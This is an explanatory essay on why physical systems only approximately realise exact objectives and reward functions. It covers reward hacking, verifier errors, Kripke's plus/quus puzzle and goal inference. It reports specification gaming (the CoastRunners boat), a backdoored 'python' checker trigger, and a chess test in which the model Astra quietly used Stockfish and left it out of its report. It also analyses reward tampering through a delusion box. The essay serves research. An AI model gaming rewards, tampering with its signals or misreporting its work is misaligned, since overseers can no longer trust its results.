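# Specifying objectives and reward functions that no physical system exactly realises

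## Exact objectives and inexact machines

An objective function is a rule that assigns a score to everything a system might do. Designers of artificial intelligence use such functions to state what a system should achieve, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to raise its score. The function is mathematical and can be exact, but the physical processes that carry it out only approximate it. A sensor or a program produces the score during training, a training run of limited length shapes the system, and a computer that rounds its numbers runs the result. This raises the question of what purpose an exact objective still serves.

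Most of the precise work on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### Basic definitions

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, write it as a list of five items:

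M = (S, A, P, r, γ)

Here S is the set of states the world can be in and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

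One example is a robot that carries parcels from a depot to the doors of an office building. A state specifies the robot's position, load and battery charge, and the transition probabilities include the chance that a lift runs late. The formal reward is 1 at any step in which a parcel reaches its addressee and 0 at every other step.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's policy is a trained neural network, which turns camera images into commands to the wheels and the gripper. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return adds them up:

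G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount keeps the sum of rewards finite even if the robot runs for ever. The discounted sum is also the undiscounted total one would expect to collect if the run had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

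Because lifts run late and the network may choose among actions at random, the same policy earns a different return on different days. The value of a policy is its average return over all the runs it could produce from the robot's starting state:

V(π) = E[G]

A policy with the highest possible value is optimal, and its usual symbol is π⋆. The regret of a policy, in the definition that *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses, is the return one should expect to lose by following it instead of the optimal one:

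Regret(π) = V(π⋆) − V(π)

A policy is ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε. Agarwal and colleagues require this from every starting state. Suppose the best possible policy delivers a parcel every 10 steps and the robot's network delivers one every 12. With γ = 0.99, the two values are about 9.46 and 7.80, so the network's regret is about 1.66, which makes it 2-optimal but not 1-optimal. Regret depends only on the formal score, so a robot can have zero regret even if the score doesn't measure anything worth having.

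### Four things and three gaps

In ordinary talk, "the robot's goal" can mean four different things. The intended goal is what the building's managers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. They want people to get their parcels undamaged and nobody to trip over the robot. The formal objective is the expected discounted number of deliveries. The implemented reward is the number the training program receives, which comes from a scanner at each door that reads the barcode of an arriving parcel and sometimes misreads it. The behaviour of the trained system is whatever the network makes the robot do.

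CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. It helps to split the proxy objective into a formula and the device that implements it, because the device can introduce errors of its own, as when a scanner misreads a barcode. This gives four levels, with a possible mismatch between each one and the next.

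The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended goal and the formal objective. If a delivery robot earns a point whenever a parcel reaches its addressee, it earns the full point even for tossing a box of glassware onto the doorstep. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for the true one. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. The learning algorithm still worked very well at raising the score, which was on average 20 percent higher than human players achieved.

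The *implementation gap* is the difference between the formal objective and the implemented reward. Suppose the scanner counts a parcel twice when the robot holds it at a slant. Training then favours a robot that stops at each door and tilts its load back and forth, although the formal objective gives no reward for tilting.

Language models are now also trained with devices that realise their objectives inexactly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such checkers make. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically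 equivalent to the reference answer. Tests of program code tend instead to accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Some misreadings do surprisingly little harm, and the arithmetic is short. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the device pays for a failure and ρ⁻ the rate at which it withholds pay for a success. If the errors depend on nothing else, then the average implemented reward, as Gupta and Joshi set it out, is

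ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r

where r is the true reward, 0 or 1. Take a scanner with ρ⁺ = 0.02 and ρ⁻ = 0.10. Summed over a run with γ = 0.99, a policy of true value V(π) gets an average score of 2 + 0.88 V(π). The scanner's figures are wrong for nearly every policy, but the order of the policies is the same as before, and the best policy is still the best.

Errors in a reward cause trouble when they depend on something the agent can bring about. Experiments on language models support this, at least in the settings tried so far. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a coding model with artificially corrupted rewards. At the noise rates they tested up to 20%, its average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, though they warn that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that the result sets no general threshold.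 In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues built a checker in which the word "python" could trigger the acceptance of a wrong answer. Accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The *behaviour gap* lies between the implemented reward and what the trained system does. The scanner read every parcel correctly, so the rewards were right throughout training, but the robot trained only in summer, on dry floors. In January there is slush in the entrance hall, which was never part of its training, and the robot turns back to the depot with its parcels still on board.

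### Why two of the gaps never close

Better wording can narrow the specification gap, and may close it for a goal as clearly defined as winning at chess. It does not narrow the implementation gap or the behaviour gap, because those are differences between a formula and a machine.

One cause is finite data. Agarwal and colleagues studied a very favourable case, with finitely many states, a known reward function and a simulator that lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state. Even so, the number of samples needed for an ε-optimal policy grows as

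|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For ε up to 1, earlier lower bounds rule out any method that does substantially better in the worst case. Halving the permitted error takes four times the data. There is a loophole for small problems. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so once ε is small enough, the only ε-optimal ones among them are exactly optimal. But the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, and no finite sample brings δ to zero. A robot that steers by camera images is a long way from that case anyhow, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that with limited data, model size and computing time a trained model almost surely misses even a well-specified objective.

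Finite precision is another cause. 0.99 has no finite binary expansion, so an ordinary binary processor stores the robot's discount factor as a nearby value. A training program also cannot add up an endless run reward by reward. If it stops after 1,000 steps, it leaves out at most γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ), or about 0.004. Such an error is tiny and can be bounded in advance, but the errors of a scanner or a training run rarely can be.

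Sensors add noise. Murphy models each observation as a function of the true state of the world and a random disturbance, and points out that a single image, say of a door, can fit many different places. The scanner detects light, which is only evidence of whether a parcel has reached its addressee. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this problem can be avoided in theory, because some reward function over the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. But using that function would require tracking how the whole history of observations bears on the hidden state, which they judge often too hard in practice.

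The function that connects the world to the reward changes when a lens gets scratched, a memory cell fails, or a technician installs a newer scanner that runs different software, even though nobody has edited the formula. The robot can also cause such a change itself, for example by knocking a scanner off the wall.

### The 2016 statement

The usual form of the question in AI safety comes from a sentence by Amodei and colleagues about this last possibility. They listed six ways an agent can earn high reward without doing what its designer meant, the last of which they called "environmental embedding". In theory, reward comes directly from the environment, but in a real system a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute it. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware. Amodei and colleagues concluded that "we cannot build a perfectly faithful implementation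 of an abstract objective function", because for certain sequences of actions the function "is physically replaced".

An abstract objective assigns a score to every possible sequence of actions. A device that computes the score is a physical object, and some sequences of actions alter it so that it no longer computes the objective. The device and the objective therefore cannot agree on every sequence. The paper acknowledges that theorists had already written about such interference under the name "wireheading". It added the general conclusion that no physical device exactly implements such an objective.

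The argument shows that there are sequences of actions on which the objective and its physical implementation disagree, but not that a given agent could carry one out or would come across one in training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) grants that an agent confined to a sealed simulator cannot affect its own task specification, but holds that an agent acting in the real world potentially can. It adds that a specification may consist of people's preferences, and that a system that gives travel directions could influence its users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. Such interference is called tampering. An implementation can also be unfaithful to its objective without tampering, since a barcode scanner that the agent cannot reach would still misread some barcodes.

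### Wrong objective or inexact realisation

A system can do harm because its objective is wrong or because it realises the right objective inexactly. Amodei and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which the system learns perfectly from unlimited data. If the results would still be harmful, the formal objective is wrong; otherwise, the learning fell short. The boat has the wrong objective, since it would keep circling its lagoon however well it learned. The robot in the slush has the right one, because with perfect learning it would carry on to the door.

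Nobody can run that test on a real system, and behaviour alone seldom settles the matter. Suppose the robot keeps driving back and forth in front of one door. The formula may include a bonus for approaching a door, which someone added to speed up learning. The scanner at that door may be counting one parcel many times. Or the network may have picked up a habit from training data in which that door happened to be busy. The robot's behaviour looks the same in all three cases. To decide between them, someone has to read the formula, check the scanner's log against a hand count, and test the network on deliveries that were not in its training data.

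Repeated trials help with part of the problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into variance, which changes between attempts, and bias, which stays the same. Erratic failures show up as variance, which one can measure by running the same task many times. The paper further divides bias into how far the behaviour deviates from the training objective and how far the training objective deviates from the intended one. Repetition does not separate these two, because both produce the same mistake every time. Measuring bias also requires already knowing the right answer, since bias is defined only relative to a target. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear targets and believed, but did not measure, that these tasks were free of serious misspecification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each miniature environment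 a performance function that the agent never sees. Comparing this function with the visible reward shows which kind of problem is present, but an office building has no such function, so the comparison is not possible there.

Further training can also help show whether the objective is right. If it is, more training should bring the robot closer to what its designers want. With a wrong objective, a stronger algorithm may do worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, it can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. The problem may appear only late in training, however. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark on which the checker's reward and the true reward diverged only from about step 250, so anyone who looked earlier would have seen steady progress.

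Even with full access to the machine, whether the objective or the machine is at fault depends partly on what we take the formal objective to be. Gupta and Joshi make this point about mathematics. Rewarding a right answer reached through faulty steps is correct if the designer wants correct final answers, but it is an error of the checker if the designer wants valid reasoning. The same is true of the broken glassware. Under "1 per parcel delivered", the scanner was correct and the formula was at fault. If the managers had written "1 per parcel delivered intact", the formula would have been right and the scanner would have been at fault, because it cannot detect breakage inside a box.

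## What makes it true that an inexact machine follows a given objective

A scanner misreads a barcode only relative to some function that it is meant to compute. In the parcel example someone wrote that function down, but it isn't obvious what makes it the function that this particular scanner is meant to compute. The scanner also perfectly realises a slightly different function, so we need a reason to call it a faulty realisation of the first. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly with calculators and brains in mind. Their arguments also apply to reward functions and to the systems that people train with them.

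### Plus, quus and the adding machine

Saul Kripke raised the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added numbers of 57 or more, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may always have meant "quus", which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, write as follows:

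x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, so nothing in them shows that you should answer 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke was asking what makes the word "plus" stand for addition; he did not doubt arithmetic itself.

In a long footnote to the book, and in lectures in 1984, he applied the same reasoning to machines. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript. Take a desk adding machine with three number wheels. For 700 + 600 it shows 300, because there is no fourth wheel to take the carry. One cog is also worn and slips now and then, so that 7 + 5 sometimes comes out as 11. The argument then runs:

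1. The machine has finitely many dispositions. It accepts finitely many inputs, and one day it will break for good.
2. Some of its outputs are what we would call errors.
3. Many functions agree with what it does, apart from outputs that we set aside as errors. Addition fits if the overflow and the slips are both errors. Addition modulo 1000, which drops everything above the hundreds, fits if only the slips are.
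4. Calling an output an error presupposes a function that the machine was meant to compute.
5. So the physical facts about the machine do not by themselves settle which function it computes.

Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and zero otherwise, where N exceeds the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ, so building a better calculator would not determine which of the two it computes.

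A machine's finite size matters more for some functions than for others. Kripke showed in his lecture that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can add but cannot multiply. To add column by column, it only has to remember whether to carry a one, but to multiply, it would need memory that grows with the length of the numbers. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, but it is an abstract object, and any physical version we build will sometimes malfunction.

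The argument depends mostly on its claim about errors, which Burgess calls the most crucial point in Kripke's discussion. "This machine is malfunctioning" is short for "this machine is malfunctioning if we consider it as an implementation of program y", though it looks like a description of a physical state. The desk machine fails at 700 + 600 if we consider it as an implementation of addition, but works as it should there if we consider it as an implementation of addition modulo 1000. Both of these may well be plain facts about wheels and cogs, and the physics leaves open only which program to put in for y.

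One response is to deny that machines miscompute. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are hardware problems and programming errors, but that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. On this view, the overflow is not the machine's fault but the mistake of whoever chose a three-wheel machine for four-digit sums. This still leaves unexplained what determines how the machine's parts are supposed to behave, since a slipping cog is a hardware problem only if it was not supposed to slip.

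### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

The sceptic about the adding machine considers only functions that resemble what the machine does. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that there is no such restriction, and that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the construction with a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from natural clocks keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Its states can therefore be divided into seven separate groups, s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. The rock is in condition a when its state is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in condition b when its state is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. It then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.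 The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor, so the wall was running WordStar by the textbook definition of computation. By that definition, it was also running a program that maximises parcel deliveries.

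Chalmers replies that the construction only matches one run. For a system to implement an automaton, it must be true that if the system were in state p, it would go to state q, however it came to be in p. The rock fails this condition, because a slightly warmer draught at 12:03 could have put it into a state that belongs to none of the seven groups. If the automaton has other states that did not occur in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

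Chalmers shows that this reply needs strengthening. If the rock has a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a sequence, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it, then it satisfies the conditionals for every automaton without input. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton that has the same input–output behaviour. If such a system always prints zero, it would count as running a program that tests numbers for primality and prints zero whatever the result. Chalmers therefore requires that the formal state have parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions affect one another as the program prescribes. Very few objects meet these requirements for a complex program.

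Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with the weaker result that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton passes through. Chalmers had already granted something close to this, so the remaining dispute is whether it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. This may or may not matter for whether a brain has a mind, which was the original subject, but it clearly matters for an objective, since people who buy a delivery robot want to know what it would do with a parcel for a different door.

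Counterfactuals therefore exclude the rock, but they do not help with the overflow and, if anything, favour the wrong function. If someone had entered 700 + 600, the machine would have shown 300, so strictly it implements addition modulo 1000, and the worn machine strictly implements some function with the slips built in. If we go only by what a machine would do, it never makes an error. Searle expected something like this, as he thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result about walls but would not help, because an observer still has to assign the zeros and ones.

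### Where a standard of correctness could come from

Saying that a machine computes whatever it would compute if nothing went wrong doesn't settle which function it computes, because we can idealise a machine in more than one way. A desk adding machine with three wheels and a worn cog adds modulo 1000 if we idealise it by replacing the cog, but it computes ordinary addition if we imagine it with endless wheels. We can only say which of these is the ideal version if we already know the function. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, disagrees and argues that a very minor elaboration of the standard account of computing a function avoids this circularity. By contrast, Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, rejects the whole idea that an artefact's function is a disposition like fragility.

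With learned systems, one can at least test how the disposition continues. In experiments by Barman and colleagues, models that had learned to add numbers up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that length and failed abruptly beyond it. Many of the six remedies they examined from the literature extended the range, some by a lot, but none eliminated the sudden drop in accuracy. They argue that a system that had learned the rule would keep adding correctly, or decline gradually as memory and precision ran out. This is a reason not to describe those networks as adders with a few limitations, but it isn't conclusive, because the desk machine also has a sharp limit at 999, and its engineer built it to add.

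The better explanation may lie with the engineer. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, holds that a specification sets the standard because people give it authority over the thing they build. *Computational Intention* calls this "normative governance" and illustrates it with a definition of the greatest common divisor. The definition can govern a program, considered as an abstract object, whose correctness is established by mathematical proof. It can also govern the physical device that runs the program, and then only experiment can show whether the device is correct. In both cases, a mismatch means that the program or device is wrong, not the definition. *Varieties of Correctness* (Turner 2018) gives infamous cases of faulty software, including the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket.

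On this view, the desk machine's answer of 300 is an error if the specification is "adds whole numbers", but not if it is "adds modulo 1000". Kripke, as Burgess reports him, thought that we overlook the problem because our computers come from people with definite intentions. Likewise, the formal reward is the standard for the parcel scanner because its designers adopted it, and it remains the standard even if the scanner falls short of it every day.

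A specification is made of words, and the people who write it are finite too, so the sceptic can ask what the engineer meant by "adds". *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) presents this as a general hazard of AI, because any rule or goal has an unspecifiable number of readings and a capable machine may find a valid one that nobody wanted. Kripke's own answer was that a way of extending a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. That is probably enough for arithmetic, since every engineer would reject 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. It helps less with a word like "delivered", which refers to the world and has borderline cases that no one has ruled on.

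The other difficulty is more serious for machine learning. A specification states what a machine ought to do, but something about the object also has to fit the specification, which is why a brick with "adds" painted on it is not a bad adding machine. The designers of the delivery robot specified a reward and a training program, but not the computation inside the network. When the robot turns back at the slush, it fails to meet the specification, but we can't tell from the specification whether the network is pursuing deliveries badly or pursuing something else well.

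The network's history might determine which objective it follows. Philosophers of biology often say that the heart's proper function is to pump blood because pumping is the reason hearts have survived. Burgess objects that natural selection involves no agent and so gives the heart no purpose, unlike the Jarvik artificial heart, which is *for* pumping. Even if we accept the biological account, it gives an awkward answer for trained systems. Training kept the network weights that raised the implemented reward, so if the scanner counts slanted parcels twice, tilting the load is part of the robot's proper function. And since the robot trained only in summer, its history fits "deliver parcels" and "deliver parcels on dry floors" equally well.

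The last candidate is simplicity. A full table of the desk machine's sums would have a million entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 999. "It adds modulo 1000, and one cog occasionally slips" fits on one line and predicts almost as well, and we can call whatever the short rule gets wrong an error. Kripke objected that no one had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. He also saw a danger of circularity, because any human measure would itself need interpreting.

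For goals, however, the philosopher Daniel Dennett has given a well-known account along these lines. We may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. This account allows for errors from the start, since a prediction can be useful without being right every time.

### Telling goals from errors of planning

To predict behaviour from a goal, we also need an assumption about how well the system pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this assumption as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. An explanation of a policy π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

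Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel for room 12 and comes to a fork. The left corridor leads to room 12 and the right one to a broom cupboard. The robot turns right every time.

| What the reward function pays for | How the planner works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching room 12 | Looks for the best action but mixes up left and right | Right |
| Entering the cupboard | Picks the best action | Right |
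| Staying out of the cupboard | Picks the worst action | Right |
| Nothing | Turns right whatever the reward | Right |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and simply return the policy. More observation would not help identify the reward function, since they assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

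One would expect simplicity to get rid of such silly explanations, but it does not. Let K(p, R) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, which is a standard way of making Occam's razor exact. From any pair that explains π, a short program can compute π itself and wrap it in a planner that ignores rewards. Writing p_π for that planner and 0 for the reward function that is zero everywhere, we get

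K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The empty explanation is therefore always among the simplest. So is a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does anyway, together with a planner that takes the best immediate reward. Reversing both parts of an explanation also costs almost nothing. If a planner seeks a reward, a planner that avoids the negative of that reward behaves identically, so simplicity cannot tell a reward function from its opposite.

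The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one can design a language that gives any chosen pair a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the exact form of every bias. If they are right, a purely observational method can go badly wrong, because whatever policy it recommends, some reward function compatible with all its observations gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

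People still constantly attribute goals to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can reveal them. So the standard that the sceptic found missing in the adding machine is missing here too, and someone has to supply it from outside.

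### Measuring how far a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, bring it in by fixing the form of the planner. They assume a system that pursues a score U, called its utility, more or less competently and is otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets the competence. In a single decision the predicted policy is

π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, a′))

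where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s and the sum runs over all available actions a′. With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best action. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best such prediction does than a random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

When there are several decisions in sequence, π_β also takes later consequences into account. The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts the same 80%. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum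 for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

The wrong turns lower the score but do not become part of the goal. In this sense, an inexact system can follow an exact objective to a greater or lesser degree. The measure still depends on the choices that Armstrong and Mindermann pointed to, but it makes them explicit. Because β may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though one could attach a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Every deterministic policy also gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, which is again the empty explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes rather than over the system's own actions.

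One of their experiments shows that choosing the objective that best predicts behaviour can give the wrong answer even when the optimisation is perfect. On a 4-by-10 grid, they computed optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched over possible goals, the score stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it maximised.

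Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related worry about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. More generally, they ask how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added, which is close to the question of plus and quus. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system, so goal-directedness is not an objective quantity. That seems right, but once we have fixed the model, how well it fits is still a fact about the system. For example, the desk machine really does fail at 700 + 600 when we consider it as an adder.

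Looking inside a system may help show whether it follows a given objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of an agent's internal states, partly because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that probes have the same trouble with added conditions. Somebody also has to choose the examples of goal-directed systems used to train the probes.

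### A chess test

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on how a single phrase is read. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's model Astra plays one game of chess against a strong program. According to the instructions, the test measured "your ability" to play chess, and only a win would score. Astra could also access the chess engine Stockfish. It used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

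Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, although using the engine looks like cheating. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition, which described it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid the engine. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game.

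Five runs of one model on one task are very few. A model that used the engine in 45% of games would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not using it in any of five. However, the contrast with the original wording is hard to attribute to chance, and further trials support it. Hoang tried 41 other configurations of the prompt three times each, then ran the five most promising ten more times each. The model used the engine in 0 of 10 runs for three of them, 1 of 10 for another and 3 of 10 for the last.

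The original 20 runs fit both a model that took "ability" to include its tools and one that understood the intended rule but broke it while it was only implicit. The new runs weaken the second explanation but don't exclude it, because a model that breaks implicit rules might still follow explicit ones. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that the distinction gives little comfort in practice. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which worked, but someone who relies on such a system needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

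## Three ways to state an objective exactly

A formal objective has to score something. It can score the numbers that reach the agent, the states of the world behind those numbers, or the result of a calculation too long for anyone to carry out. The choice determines which part is exact and which part a machine has to approximate. For the delivery robot, the options look like this:

| What the objective scores | Example | What is left to approximate |
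|---|---|---|
| A signal | The total of the scanner's readings | The match between the signal and what people want |
| States of the world | The number of parcels that are with their addressees | The model of the world, and what counts as a parcel in it |
| The result of an ideal computation | How good the managers would judge the outcome after unlimited reflection | The result of the computation |

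### Objectives over a signal

"Maximise the number received" is the easiest objective to write down, because the robot's program can add up its scanner readings without defining a parcel or an addressee. But an agent that controls its own inputs can satisfy such an objective without delivering anything.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any program, including one that always reports the maximum reward of 1.

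Let P be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. If it programs the box to report 1, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most P r̄ + (1 − P), because it gets r̄ if there is a box and no more than 1 if there isn't. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that honestly earns 0.1 per step switches by the time P passes 0.53. One that earns 0.9 may not switch until P reaches 0.91, but only an agent that already gets the maximum reward has nothing to gain by switching. Ring and Orseau assume an idealised learner that has explored enough to become this confident, and they offer arguments rather than full proofs.

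They applied the same reasoning to three other agents. The first gets value only once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If it can fake the evidence in 3 steps but needs 10 to reach the goal, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. The second agent's objective is to predict its inputs correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. The third agent's objective is to learn as much as possible about its environment. Given full knowledge of how the environment works, the best policy for this agent does not consistently use the box, because a sequence the agent wrote itself can't rule out any hypotheses about the world outside.

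The third agent's objective is also a function of its inputs, but it doesn't have this weakness. An objective over a signal has the weakness when the agent can satisfy it with an input it could write in advance, as it can with a count of parcels.

An agent with a box that always reports 1 is not necessarily inactive or harmless if the world can overwrite its program. Ring and Orseau also considered this possibility. In a simple case, where the only alternative program always earns zero, the best reward-seeking policy is the same as the best policy for an agent whose only goal is to keep its own program intact. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents tamper in this way.

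### Objectives over a model of the world

The obvious remedy is to score parcels instead of readings, but the robot has no direct access to parcels, so the objective has to refer to the robot's model of the world. Bill Hibbard proposed doing this with a *model-based utility function*. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he argues that such functions avoid self-delusion.

The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. The model has internal states, which stand for things the agent can't observe directly, such as a parcel inside a closed room. The utility function scores sequences of these states, and the agent averages over the sequences that might be true:

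u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) U(z)

Here z is a possible sequence of the model's states, U(z) is its score, and the sum runs over all such sequences. Suppose the robot considers holding a spare barcode label in front of a scanner while the parcel stays in the depot. The scanner would report a delivery, so an objective over the signal would give 1. But the robot's model gives perhaps a 1% chance that the parcel is with its addressee afterwards, so the model-based score is 0.01. The robot makes this forecast before it acts, while its model is still sound, so it has no reason to deceive itself.

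The protection depends on how accurate the model is. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. That is a fair reply to the charge that model-based functions are unusually fragile. However, while a bad model spoils the plans of an agent that adds up readings without changing its objective, in a model-based agent it also changes what the objective refers to.

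If the function scores how satisfied people are, another difficulty is that the agent could raise the score by changing the people. To address this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that scores outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, it would score next year's building by what its occupants want now.

### When the model's categories change

To write U, a designer has to know what the model's states mean. A designer can know this for a model built by hand, like the maps in a self-driving car, but Hibbard expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand. A model may also change after the designer has attached a goal to it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement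 of atoms, as in classical physics. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer refer to anything in it.

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. He proposes translating the new model back into the old one. Let O₀ be the old set of states, on which the utility function U is defined, and let O₁ be the new set. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

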